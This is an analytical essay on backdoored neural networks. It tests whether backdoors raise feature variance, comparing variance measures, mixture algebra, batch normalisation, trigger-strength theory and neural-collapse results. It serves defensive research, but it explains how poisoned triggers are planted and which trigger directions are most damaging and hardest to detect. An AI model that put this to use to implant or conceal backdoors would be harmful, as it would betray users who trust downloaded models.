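# Feature variance in backdoored neural networks: whether it rises, and whether it can guide defences

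## The claim, and the quantities called feature variance

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a rare word in a sentence, it produces the output the attacker chose. Research on backdoors began in 2017, mostly with image classifiers, and has since spread to language models. Because a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests, many defences instead check the network's intermediate values for statistical traces of the backdoor.

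A backdoor may leave a trace in the variance of a network's internal values. In 2024 a group working on model compression reported that these values vary at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones, and designed a defence that reduces the variance. The claim is hard to assess because "feature variance" can mean several quantities, and a backdoor could raise one while lowering another.

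### A backdoored image classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find U.S. traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. In one version, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The target class, the label the attacker wants for triggered inputs, was "speed limit". The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR). Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a comparable model without a backdoor, so a customer who tested it only on clean images would have had little reason to reject it. The researchers also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

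The network learned this behaviour from poisoned training data, in which some images carried both the trigger and a false label. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Gu and colleagues give no rate for the traffic-sign models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, used a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a 3-by-3-pixel patch in 32-by-32-pixel images, their backdoored model had an ASR of 96.00% and a clean accuracy of 96.36%. Lower rates are more common. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often use 1% and 5%. Some attacks, called "clean-label" attacks, leave the correct labels on the poisoned examples.

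Victims usually acquire a backdoor either by training a model on a dataset that somebody else has poisoned or by downloading a finished model that already contains the backdoor. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, point out that people often download both datasets and models without verifying them. An attacker who supplies the model has more freedom than one who supplies only the data, because they can control the whole training process or, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes, modify a pretrained model directly.

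The two cases differ in what data is available for measuring feature variance. The owner of a poisoned dataset has triggered examples, even without knowing which they are, whereas someone who downloads a model often has only the model and a modest supply of clean inputs.

### Features and their statistics

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes each sum through a simple function. In symbols, a = φ(Wa′ + b), where a′ is the previous layer's list of outputs, W and b are weights and offsets learned in training, and φ is often the "ReLU" function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of a are the layer's features, or activations, for a given input. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a layer's features form several channels, each a grid of values produced by applying one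 small filter at every position in the image.

Suppose one feature takes the values 6, 4, 2 and 0 on four inputs. Its mean is 3. The deviations from the mean are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the variance is the average of their squares, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If a second feature takes the values 4, 6, 0 and 2 on the same inputs, its mean is also 3 and its deviations are 1, 3, −3 and −1. The covariance of the two features is the average product of their deviations, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. A positive covariance means the features tend to rise and fall together. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of features in a layer, with the variances on its diagonal.

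Many image networks contain layers that adjust these statistics. Batch normalisation takes each channel, subtracts its mean over the current batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and applies a learned scale and shift. The network keeps running averages of the means and variances during training and uses them afterwards. A downloaded model therefore includes estimates of its features' means and variances on the training data, including any poisoned examples.

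The setting of the 2024 claim is knowledge distillation, which compresses a model by training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" on training examples. In the basic form, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. In feature distillation, it also learns to reproduce the teacher's features at intermediate layers, and it may pick up a backdoor as well. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tested this on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. They uploaded a backdoored image classifier, downloaded it from a second account and distilled it, and the trigger still worked on the student.

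### The claim and its stated origin

Chen and colleagues report that the feature variance of a backdoored model "typically exhibits an increase of at least 30%" over that of a clean one. They call this finding the cornerstone of their method, RobustKD, which alters the teacher's features to lower their variance before the student copies them. Their introduction gives no percentage and describes the variances of the backdoored models only as "significantly larger", based on a comparison that used 100 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes.

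Chen and colleagues write that the activations of a backdoored model become "disorderly" as an input passes through the network. They credit this idea to *Linkbreaker* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by a separate group on a different kind of defence. They then propose variance as a measure of the disorder, introducing this step with the word "intuitively".

The central observation in the abstract of *Linkbreaker* is that a backdoor consists of a link between the trigger and a particular cluster of neurons. The defence uses a consistency check to identify the compromised neurons and has the model predict from the remaining, benign ones. The abstract doesn't use the words "disorderly" or "variance", and if anything the backdoor it describes sounds orderly, since a specific set of neurons responds to a specific pattern. Variance would also be a poor measure of disorder here.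 Four features with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a variance of 12, yet they might come from a network in which one neuron does exactly the same thing every time the trigger appears. The 2022 paper reasonably supports the idea that backdoors leave marks on activations, but the claim that variance rises has to rest on the 2024 measurements.

Chen and colleagues offer a "potential explanation" for the increase. They suggest that a clean model spreads its attention over an image, whereas a backdoored model concentrates on the region with the trigger, and that this concentration makes the feature values more uneven. The explanation is plausible for triggered inputs, and older evidence supports it. Gu and colleagues compared the average activations of a backdoored traffic-sign model on clean and triggered images, and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active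 only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons.

A clean image, however, has no trigger region for the model to concentrate on. The explanation therefore gives no direct reason to expect higher variance on clean inputs, which are often the only inputs a defender has. For variance to rise on them, learning the trigger would also have to change how the network represents clean inputs. That may happen, but it is a separate hypothesis. The activation maps of Gu and colleagues cannot settle it because they compare two kinds of input to one backdoored model, rather than comparing clean inputs across different models.

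### Three quantities with one name

Three quantities in this literature could each reasonably go by the name of feature variance.

Within-example variance is the variance of all the feature values that a single input produces at one layer of the network. It is the closest match to what Chen and colleagues measured, since they obtained one value for each of their 100 images.

Across-input variance is the spread of a single feature's value over many inputs. It gives one number per feature, which researchers may then average over the layer. Batch normalisation stores variances of this type.

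Within-class variance is the spread of feature vectors around the mean of their own class. For example, it measures how far the feature vectors for cats lie from the cat mean and those for dogs from the dog mean, but not how far cats lie from dogs.

A small invented example shows how much the three quantities can differ. Two networks, A and B, each process the same four images and produce four features per image.

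| Input | Class | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 4, 2 |
| 2 | cat | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 8, 10, 2, 4 |
| 3 | dog | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 8, 6, 2, 0 |
| 4 | dog | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 6, 8, 0, 2 |

The within-example variance is computed along a row. Input 1 in network A has a mean of 5 and every value is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. In network B the same input has a mean of 6 and deviations of 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the variance is 10. The across-input variance is computed down a column. The first feature takes the values 6, 4, 2 and 0 in network A, with variance 5, and 10, 8, 8 and 6 in network B, with variance 2. The within-class variance uses separate means for the two cats and the two dogs. In both networks every value is 1 away from its class mean, so the variance is again 1. The results, averaged over all inputs and features, are as follows.

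| Quantity | Network A | Network B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-example variance | 1 | 10 | ten times higher |
| Across-input variance | 5 | 2 | 60% lower |
| Within-class variance | 1 | 1 | none |

If A were a clean model and B a backdoored one, three researchers could report a large increase, a large decrease and no effect, and all of them would have done their sums correctly. The within-example figure is high in network B because its first two features are larger than its last two for every input. This constant gap between neurons has no influence on the other two measures, which compare each feature only with itself. The across-input figure falls because the class means lie closer together in B. (Across-input variance is the sum of the within-class variance and the variance between class means, here 1 + 4 for network A and 1 + 1 for network B.)

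Real attacks can similarly make the measures disagree. One attack Chen and colleagues used, which they call CKD, drives certain neurons of the teacher towards a fixed value when the trigger is present. A neuron that always takes the same value on triggered inputs has no across-input variance on those inputs, but it increases the within-example variance of each input if that value is far from those of the surrounding neurons.

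### What a testable version of the claim must fix

The statement that backdoored models have at least 30% more feature variance becomes testable once it specifies five things.

- The first is the variance itself. For a convolutional layer even "within-example" is incomplete, because one can pool all channels and positions together, or take the variance over positions inside each channel. The explanation about trigger regions concerns positions, so it bears more directly on the second option. The formula for RobustKD's loss does not resolve the matter, since the paper defines its symbol Var only as "the variance operation".

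- The layer also matters, because a backdoor need not show up at the same depth in every network. In a backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that were dedicated to the trigger. In the traffic-sign models they found no such filters, only the dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer. Batch normalisation adds a complication. Immediately after the normalisation step, a channel's variance over a training batch is simply the square of the learned scale, whatever it was before, so measurements on either side of that step can disagree.

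- The inputs may be clean, triggered or a mixture. An increase on triggered inputs would help a defender to recognise an attack in progress, while an increase on clean inputs would help to screen a downloaded model. In a mixture, the across-input variance depends on the proportion of triggered inputs as well as on the model. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the 100 images in their comparison carried triggers.

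- Variance depends on scale, and the scale of a layer can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network one can multiply a layer's weights and offsets by 1.14 and divide the next layer's weights by 1.14, and every output stays the same. The features in between are 14% larger and their variance is 30% higher (1.14² ≈ 1.30). A raw difference of 30% is therefore possible between two networks that behave identically. Ratios avoid this problem, although they bring in something else to measure. In the invented example, within-class variance divided by the variance between class means goes from 0.25 to 1, even though the within-class variance itself does not move. NC1, a measure from research on how tightly trained classifiers cluster each class, is a more elaborate ratio of this kind.

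- The clean models in the comparison should match the backdoored ones in architecture, data and training. Yang and colleagues, for instance, insert backdoors into classifiers that are already accurate, so a fair clean counterpart would need the same amount of extra training on clean data. Similar overall accuracy is not enough to establish a match. In the traffic-sign experiments, a model whose trigger was a picture of a bomb had an average clean accuracy of 87.1%, less than three points below the baseline, yet it recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, where the baseline recognised 88.3%. There should also be several clean models. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different features, and an increase of 30% means little until one knows how much clean models differ among themselves.

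The choice of attack also limits any result. Abad and colleagues note that some attacks are conspicuous in the image but hard to detect in the features, while others are the reverse. They also found that researchers test defences mostly on a few older attacks with visible triggers and on networks from the ResNet family. Wu and colleagues warn that differences in set-up between papers have led to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions. A 30% difference under one attack on one architecture would be a real observation, but it might not hold for backdoored models in general.

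## What statistical theory predicts

Algebra alone shows that the share of triggered inputs, the scale of a layer and the batch-normalisation step can each change a measured variance by more than 30%, sometimes downwards. Other theoretical work derives properties of backdoored models from assumptions about the data. In one such derivation, the target class has the largest variance of any class, and in another, the most damaging triggers point in the direction where the data vary least.

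### Mixing clean and triggered inputs

Consider one feature in a backdoored model. On clean inputs it has mean m and variance s², and on triggered inputs it has mean m + d and variance t², so the gap between the means is d. If a share r of the inputs carry the trigger, the mean over all inputs is m + rd. Clean inputs lie rd below this on average, and their mean squared deviation from it is s² + r²d². Triggered inputs lie (1 − r)d above it, and their figure is t² + (1 − r)²d². Weighting the two figures by 1 − r and r gives the variance of the mixture:

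V = (1 − r)s² + rt² + r(1 − r)d²

The first two terms average the variances of the two groups, and the last comes from the distance between their means. On a poisoned training set, r is the poisoning rate.

If r = 0.05, s = 1, t = 0.8 and d = 4, the three terms are 0.950, 0.032 and 0.760, and the mixture variance is 1.742. Here t is below s because there is evidence that triggered inputs vary less than clean ones. If the same feature has a variance of 1 in a comparable clean model, its variance in the backdoored model is 74% higher when measured on that model's own training data. On clean inputs alone the variance is unchanged at 1, and on triggered inputs alone it is 0.64, a fall of 36%. The result also depends heavily on the share of triggered inputs.

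| Share of triggered inputs | Variance | Change from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | none |
| 1% | 1.155 | 15% higher |
| 5% | 1.742 | 74% higher |
| 10% | 2.404 | 140% higher |
| 50% | 4.820 | 382% higher |
| 100% | 0.640 | 36% lower |

For an increase of 30%, the gap d therefore has to be about 2.6 times the clean standard deviation at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about 5.5 times at 1%.

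Some neurons do show a clear gap between clean and triggered inputs. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, plotted the activations of a neuron near the end of a ResNet-18 image classifier on the same CIFAR-10 images with and without the trigger. The two distributions were visibly apart in the backdoored model but almost coincided in the clean one. *UNIT* (2024) describes a similar comparison of 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. Activations were much higher on the triggered inputs in backdoored models, with no visible difference in a clean model. Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, report that clean and poisoned data have "significantly different moments" in the neurons responsible for a backdoor (a distribution's moments include its mean and variance).

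The comparison in *UNIT*, however, covers only the 1% of neurons in one layer that matter most to the model's output on triggered inputs. If 1% of a layer's neurons behave like the example above and the rest keep a variance of 1, the layer's average variance on the poisoned training set rises by only 0.7%, so a backdoor that is obvious in a few neurons can be almost invisible in the layer average. For the average to rise by 30%, about 40% of the neurons would have to behave like the example, or the gap in the selected 1% would have to be around 25 standard deviations.

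The same algebra applies to within-example variance, the quantity closest to the one in the 2024 claim, if neurons take the place of inputs. Suppose that on a given input a share k of the neurons average D higher than the rest. The difference between the two groups adds k(1 − k)D² to the variance of that input's features. In the earlier example of 0, 0, 0 and 8, k is a quarter and D is 8, so this term accounts for the whole variance of 12. If a trigger raises 1% of the neurons in an otherwise even layer, D must be about 5.5 standard deviations for the within-example variance to rise by 30%. An increase on triggered inputs is therefore quite plausible. On clean inputs those neurons may stay inactive, in which case the formula predicts no increase.

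For many features, d becomes a vector of gaps, and the last term of the mixture formula becomes a matrix that adds variance only along that vector. Methods for finding poisoned training examples look for this extra variance, and the two groups are guaranteed to separate if the gap is large enough. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, apply a similar decomposition to input data and conclude that poisoning should barely change the covariance matrix, assuming that the poisoning rate is small and that the trigger is small compared with the class means. Their experiment with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on handwritten digits agrees with this. Poisoning only slightly increased the largest eigenvalue of the loss curvature, which in such a model is a weighted covariance matrix of the inputs. Assuming a small trigger is reasonable for the pixels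 of an image with a small patch in one corner. It is much less safe for the later layers of a network that has learned to respond to the patch, since d may be large there.

### Scale and batch normalisation

The rescaling by 1.14 in the previous section works with any positive number c, because the ReLU function satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z), a property called positive homogeneity. Rescaling by c multiplies the layer's variance by c² and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use the same property in their proofs in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*.

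Since c can be any positive number, the function a network computes does not limit its raw feature variance. Choosing a different c for each neuron also changes the spread between neurons, and so the within-example variance. In practice, most training methods penalise large weights, which discourages a network from having one very large layer and one very small one, so two models with the same training recipe probably end up at similar scales. A different penalty or a longer training run could still shift those scales. Ratios within a single model are more reliable. In the worked example, the triggered variance is 0.64 times the clean variance whatever c is.

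Batch normalisation removes the scale of the incoming values, but it brings in the poisoned training data. Li and colleagues write the output of a normalised neuron as

γ(z − M)/√V + β

where z is the incoming value, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and M and V are the mean and variance that the layer stored during training on the poisoned set. Over that set the output has a variance of γ², which one might call its nominal variance. On clean inputs alone the variance is γ²s²/V. In the worked example this is γ²/1.742, or 57% of the nominal figure. Triggered inputs have 0.64/1.742, or 37%. Neither group reaches 100% because the nominal figure also includes the distance between them.

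In a clean model, the stored variance describes clean data, so clean inputs have roughly the full nominal variance after normalisation. If γ is the same in both models, the variance of clean inputs after normalisation is 43% lower in the backdoored model, because its stored variance is 74% higher while its clean variance before normalisation is the same. But training also adjusts γ, and a value 1.32 times larger in the backdoored model would cancel the decrease. Theory therefore does not predict whether the raw variance after normalisation rises or falls. It does predict a mismatch between the stored variance and the variance on clean inputs, which a defender can measure without any triggered examples. Zheng and colleagues base one of their detection methods on a mismatch of this kind. A mismatch can also arise without a backdoor, for example when the defender's images differ from the training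 images in brightness or cropping.

### The argument that the target class varies most

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) claim more specifically, in *IBD-PSC*, that the target class in a backdoored model has a larger feature variance than any other class. The theoretical explanation in their appendix of how their detection method works depends on this claim. The method detects triggered inputs while a model is in use. The defender multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in a growing number of batch-normalisation layers, starting from the last, and records how confident the model remains in its original prediction. In experiments with backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, the confidence fell for clean inputs and hardly changed for triggered ones. In a clean model, it fell at almost the same rate for both.

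Hou and colleagues group inputs by the class the model predicts. They assume that each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and the same spread in every direction, and that the groups have equal weight. They also assume that the trigger is very small, so its effect on the features is approximately a linear shift. The features of a triggered input must then fall where the target class's Gaussian has a higher density than that of every other class.

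For a single feature with value b, taking logarithms turns this condition into an inequality:

(b − μ_other)²/2σ²_other − (b − μ_target)²/2σ²_target + constant > 0

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each class. The coefficient of b² is positive when σ²_target is larger than σ²_other and negative when σ²_target is smaller. If the coefficient is negative, the left side of the inequality falls below zero for extreme values of b. Hou and colleagues require the inequality to hold for all feature values, "or at least most" of them, and conclude that the target class must have the larger variance. They also argue intuitively that points very far from every centre most probably come from the widest Gaussian.

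The conclusion does not follow. No model could satisfy the inequality for all feature values. Every probability density integrates to 1, so one density cannot exceed another of equal weight everywhere. A model that satisfied the inequality everywhere would also assign every clean input to the target class.

If the inequality only has to hold for most of the features that occur, the target class can have the smaller variance. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the ordinary class, and mean 6 and variance 0.64 in the target class, and the trigger adds 6 to it. The target class then has the higher density between about 3.3 and 30. The negative coefficient matters only beyond 30, where there are no inputs. Triggered inputs from the ordinary class have mean 6 and variance 1, so the model assigns 99.6% of them to the target class. It classifies more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly.

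The assumption of a small trigger is also doubtful. Hou and colleagues assume that the trigger vector's length is far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. One of their triggers is a 3-by-3 black-and-white patch on a colour image, which covers 27 pixel values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, its length is 2.6. Another of their attacks rotates the whole image by sixteen degrees.

Their experiments also disagree with the theorem in places. The theorem implies that if the defender amplifies any one batch-normalisation layer strongly enough, the backdoored model will assign clean inputs to the target class. They tried this with four attacks and three layers. At a factor of 100,000, at least 94% of clean inputs went to the target class in ten of the twelve cases. However, the share was 0.44% for one attack when the first layer was amplified, and it levelled off at 29% for the patch attack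 when the fifteenth layer was amplified. Positive homogeneity is a likely reason. When features become extremely large, the offsets in later layers stop mattering, and the prediction depends on the direction of the feature vector. Whether that direction leads to the target class may have nothing to do with variance.

None of this invalidates the detector, which relies on observed changes in confidence. The target class may still have a larger variance in some measurements, and the mixture formula gives a better reason to expect this. Suppose an attacker takes a dataset with ten equally sized classes, adds the trigger to a random 5% of the examples, and gives them all the target label. Clean members of the target class then make up 9.5% of the dataset and triggered examples 5%, so about 34% of the examples with the target label carry the trigger. If the two groups have equal variances, a distance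 of only 1.15 standard deviations between their means raises the variance of the target class by 30%. This increase applies to the poisoned training set with its false labels, and disappears on a clean test set, which contains no triggered examples.

### Trigger strength and low-variance directions

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study a simpler model in which they can calculate the effect of poisoning precisely. The model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix. The attacker takes some examples of class −1, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction v, and changes their labels to +1. A linear classifier then learns a weight vector θ from the poisoned data, with a penalty on large weights, and assigns an input x to class +1 when the score θ·x is positive.

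This analysis lets the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, whereas much earlier theory assumes far more examples than dimensions. The experiments on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars used about 9,600 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values.

The trigger's strength at test time, α_test, is separate from its strength in training and stays fixed. For example, an attacker may be able to edit training images heavily but only put a small sticker on a real stop sign. The test trigger adds α_test × (θ·v) to the score, so the attack succeeds more often when θ·v, the weight on the trigger direction, is large. It succeeds less often when θ·μ, the weight on the real difference between the classes, is large.

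One might expect a stronger training trigger always to produce a stronger backdoor. For the squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between each score and the correct label, Flynn and colleagues instead find that the average weight on the trigger direction is approximately

θ·v = Pα/(Q + Rα²)

where P, Q and R are positive and do not depend on α. The formula holds if the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes, which is typical of small patches. The weight first rises with α, reaches its maximum at α = √(Q/R), and then falls. With a poisoning rate of 5% and the other constants of the model set to 1 for illustration, P is 0.145, Q is 2 and R is 0.0975. The weight is then 0.069 at a strength of 1, 0.164 at the peak near 4.5, and 0.071 at a strength of 20. A very strong training trigger leaves about as much of a mark as a weak one.

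The weight that the classifier puts on the trigger explains this. A weak trigger barely distinguishes the poisoned examples from ordinary members of class −1, so training gives it little weight. A very strong trigger distinguishes them so well that a tiny weight is enough to give them the right score, and increasing the weight further would reduce the loss by almost nothing. With such a tiny weight, a much weaker trigger at test time hardly changes the score. For more general losses, including the logistic loss common in classification, Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks at a finite trigger strength and eventually shrinks towards zero as the strength increases.

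Meanwhile, the weight on the real class difference grows with α, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit interfere less with learning from the clean ones. The larger weight lowers attack success further and raises clean accuracy. The gain in accuracy depends on the random error that limited data leaves in the learned weights. With unlimited data and strong triggers, the larger weight would increase the typical score and the spread of scores in proportion, so accuracy would not change.

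The researchers then trained ResNet-18 networks on the aeroplane and car images, with a 2-by-2-pixel patch as the trigger and 25 runs per setting. Clean accuracy again rose with the strength of the training trigger, and attack success peaked and then declined. The linear theory does not cover such networks, so these results support the pattern but do not test the formula.

The formula depends on the trigger's direction through the covariance matrix of the clean data. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the data along them. When v is an eigenvector with variance s_v², both P and R are proportional to 1/(λ + τs_v²), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and τ is a positive constant that does not depend on the trigger. The weight on the trigger direction increases with this quantity at every training strength,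 so it is largest when v is the direction in which the data vary least. Flynn and colleagues ran simulations with variances between 0.20 and 1.80 along the trigger direction. By their formula, the peak weight at 0.20 is about 1.8 times the peak at 1.80.

Intuitively, if clean inputs have low variance along a direction v, a large weight on v hardly changes their scores, so training on clean data does little to shrink that weight. In a high-variance direction, the same weight would add a lot of noise to the clean scores. The proof covers only the squared loss, but the pattern also appeared in experiments with logistic regression and ResNet-18.

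In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had already proved a related result for Gaussian data, in which the best direction for a trigger of a given size is also the one with the smallest variance. Larger triggers always help the attacker in their analysis because the training and test triggers are identical, so the result does not conflict with the peak that Flynn and colleagues found. The experimental support is weaker than the proof. In their simulation, the low-variance direction was also perpendicular to the line between the class means, so either property could explain why the attack worked best there. In their tests on CIFAR-10, three of four attacks caused larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions. But they defined relative change as the shift divided by the standard deviation, which makes the same shift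 look larger where the variance is small.

In the extreme case, the clean data do not vary along the trigger direction, as with a corner pixel that is black in every image. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, if the clean data also have a mean of zero along this direction, a linear model can contain a working backdoor and still give the same outputs as the clean model on every clean input. Then no statistic of the model's outputs on clean inputs, including their variance, could reveal the backdoor.

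### What low input variance means for deep features

The directions in these theorems are directions in the classifier's input data. A linear classifier has no intermediate features, and training changes its weights but not its inputs. The variance of the clean inputs is therefore the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the theory of Flynn and colleagues neither predicts nor rules out a 30% increase in feature variance. Their ResNet-18 experiment does not settle the question either, because they computed its low-variance directions from the covariance matrix of the pixels rather than from the network's internal features.

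For the linear model, the variance of one learned quantity, the score, has been calculated. In logistic regression on the CIFAR-10 images, the class difference accounts for about 80% of the score's variance on test inputs, and random error in the weights accounts for nearly 20%. The terms that involve the trigger direction contribute less than 0.5% in total. The trigger direction therefore adds almost nothing to the variance of the output on clean data, at least in this model.

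On poisoned training data, however, the trigger adds r(1 − r)α² to the variance along its direction. With a poisoning rate of 5% and a strength of 0.5, this is about 0.012. That is an increase of 1.2% if the clean variance along that direction is 1, but it more than doubles the variance if the clean variance is 0.01. A trigger in a low-variance direction may therefore be the most damaging, but it is also the easiest to detect for a defender who has the poisoned data and compares the variance along each direction with its normal level. The total variance over all directions would hardly change in either case.

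A deep network can also turn a direction with little variance in the pixels into one with high variance in its features. To respond to a small patch, it has to amplify a slight difference in the input into a large gap d at some later layer. Low variance at the input is therefore compatible with high variance inside the network on triggered inputs or mixtures. The outcome on clean inputs remains open, and Flynn and colleagues leave extending their theory to learned features for future work. Wang and colleagues allow their inputs to be the features of a neural network, but they treat those features as given in their theorems. This fits the case where a victim downloads a clean network, freezes it and trains only a new final layer on poisoned data. The backdoor then sits entirely in that last layer, and the variance of the features on clean inputs does not change.

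## Direct comparisons of backdoored and clean image classifiers

Theory does not settle how a backdoor affects the variance of deep features on clean inputs, so the effect has to be measured. Chen and colleagues compared backdoored and clean classifiers on individual images and found higher variance in the backdoored ones under every attack they tried. A second group compared the spread within classes and found a very large increase on one dataset and practically none on two others.

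### The measurement behind the 30% figure

Chen and colleagues passed 100 random CIFAR-100 images through normal models and through models backdoored with BadNets, CKD or the latent backdoor attack, which ties the trigger to features in the middle layers of the network. Their plot, with one variance per image and model, shows higher values for all three backdoored models. They present no other comparison of variances. The figure of "at least 30%" appears only at the end of the paper, where they attribute it to "comprehensive experiments".

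The comparison seems to measure within-example variance, because it gives one value per image and 100 random images from a hundred classes would be too few to estimate within-class variance. Chen and colleagues don't confirm which layer or architecture they used. The layer may be the last distillation layer, just before the final classification layer, because RobustKD's loss function uses the variance there. The architecture was probably a 28-layer wide residual network or a larger PyramidNet, since those were the CIFAR-100 teachers in the later experiments.

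They also give no error bars and do not report how many models they trained per attack, how they trained the normal ones, or whether they corrected for feature scale. The BadNets model has no published clean accuracy or ASR, because the later experiments use other attacks.

Measuring a hundred images does not make up for training too few models. The images show how variance differs from image to image, but all the values from one model share its starting weights and feature scale. A chance difference in scale could therefore raise the variance of every image by the same 30%, which would look like a consistent effect. The agreement between three attacks is slightly better evidence. But if there was only one normal model, it would have the lowest variance of the four a quarter of the time even if backdoors had no effect.

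Chen and colleagues treat the success of their defence as further evidence that backdoors raise feature variance, but reducing variance could damage a backdoor even if the backdoor had not raised it. Their test of an adaptive attacker is more informative. They added a penalty on feature variance to the CKD attack, and the resulting teacher still had an ASR of 90.56%, against 94.14% for an ordinary CKD teacher of the same architecture. Clean accuracy was three points lower, at 75.47%. They do not report how far the variance fell, but if the penalty worked, high variance is a side effect of some backdoors rather than a requirement for them.

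### Neural collapse and NC1

For within-class variance, there is a well-studied picture of what a clean model should look like. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens when training continues after a classifier has practically stopped making errors on its training data. They trained 480 models, covering three families of networks and seven image datasets, and followed the features that enter the final classification layer. Four regularities emerged, which they named neural collapse:

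- NC1: the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible.
- NC3: the final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
- NC4: the network's prediction coincides with the class whose mean is nearest.

They measured the first of these with the formula

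NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the features around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean, C is the number of classes, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse. An ordinary inverse usually does not exist, because C class means differ along at most C − 1 directions and the layer typically has more features than that. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B along those directions and is zero along all others. Papyan and colleagues describe the result as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the spread within classes as the noise and the spread between them as the signal.

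NC1 is therefore a relative measure. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that it falls when features vary less within classes, but also when the class means move apart and the variation within classes stays the same. A higher NC1 in a backdoored model could mean that its features vary more within classes or that its class means are closer together.

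Papers also define NC1 differently, so their values are comparable only if the formulas match. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines it as tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), the ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance. This ratio is 0.25 for the invented network A in the first section and 1 for network B, but the standard NC1 is zero for both. The standard formula uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores variation at right angles to the line between the cat mean and the dog mean. The two cats in network A, with features 6, 4, 6, 4 and 4, 6, 4, 6, differ in such a direction.

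Results for the last layer also may not hold for earlier layers. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features of practical networks usually have lower within-class variability than intermediate ones, though they never collapse completely.

### NC1 in backdoored classifiers

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024; not the Gu of *BadNets*) reasoned that a backdoor should disturb this structure, because neural collapse treats all classes alike, whereas a backdoor makes one class accept inputs from all the others. They trained clean and backdoored models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the poisoned datasets, a fixed share of the images from non-target classes carried the trigger and the target label. The researchers calculated NC1 over the whole training set, including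 the triggered examples.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | NC1 | Compared with the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | none | 0.157 | |
| GTSRB | 5% | 1.348 | 8.6 times as high |
| GTSRB | 10% | 2.254 | 14 times as high |
| GTSRB | 20% | 5.062 | 32 times as high |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 0.892 | |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.917 | 3% higher |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.883 | 1% lower |

On CIFAR-10 they found no significant difference.

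The increase in NC1 on GTSRB is very large. CIFAR-100 shows almost no effect, although Gu, Javidi and colleagues write that NC1 converged significantly less on both datasets. They also write that clean models collapse at least as far as backdoored ones on every metric, but the 5% model on CIFAR-100 contradicts this. The NC1 values have no error bars, although the paper averages most of its defence tests over five or ten trials. The 3% difference on CIFAR-100 could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the factor of 8.6 on GTSRB, and even less likely to explain why NC1 there rises with the poisoning rate across all three backdoored models.

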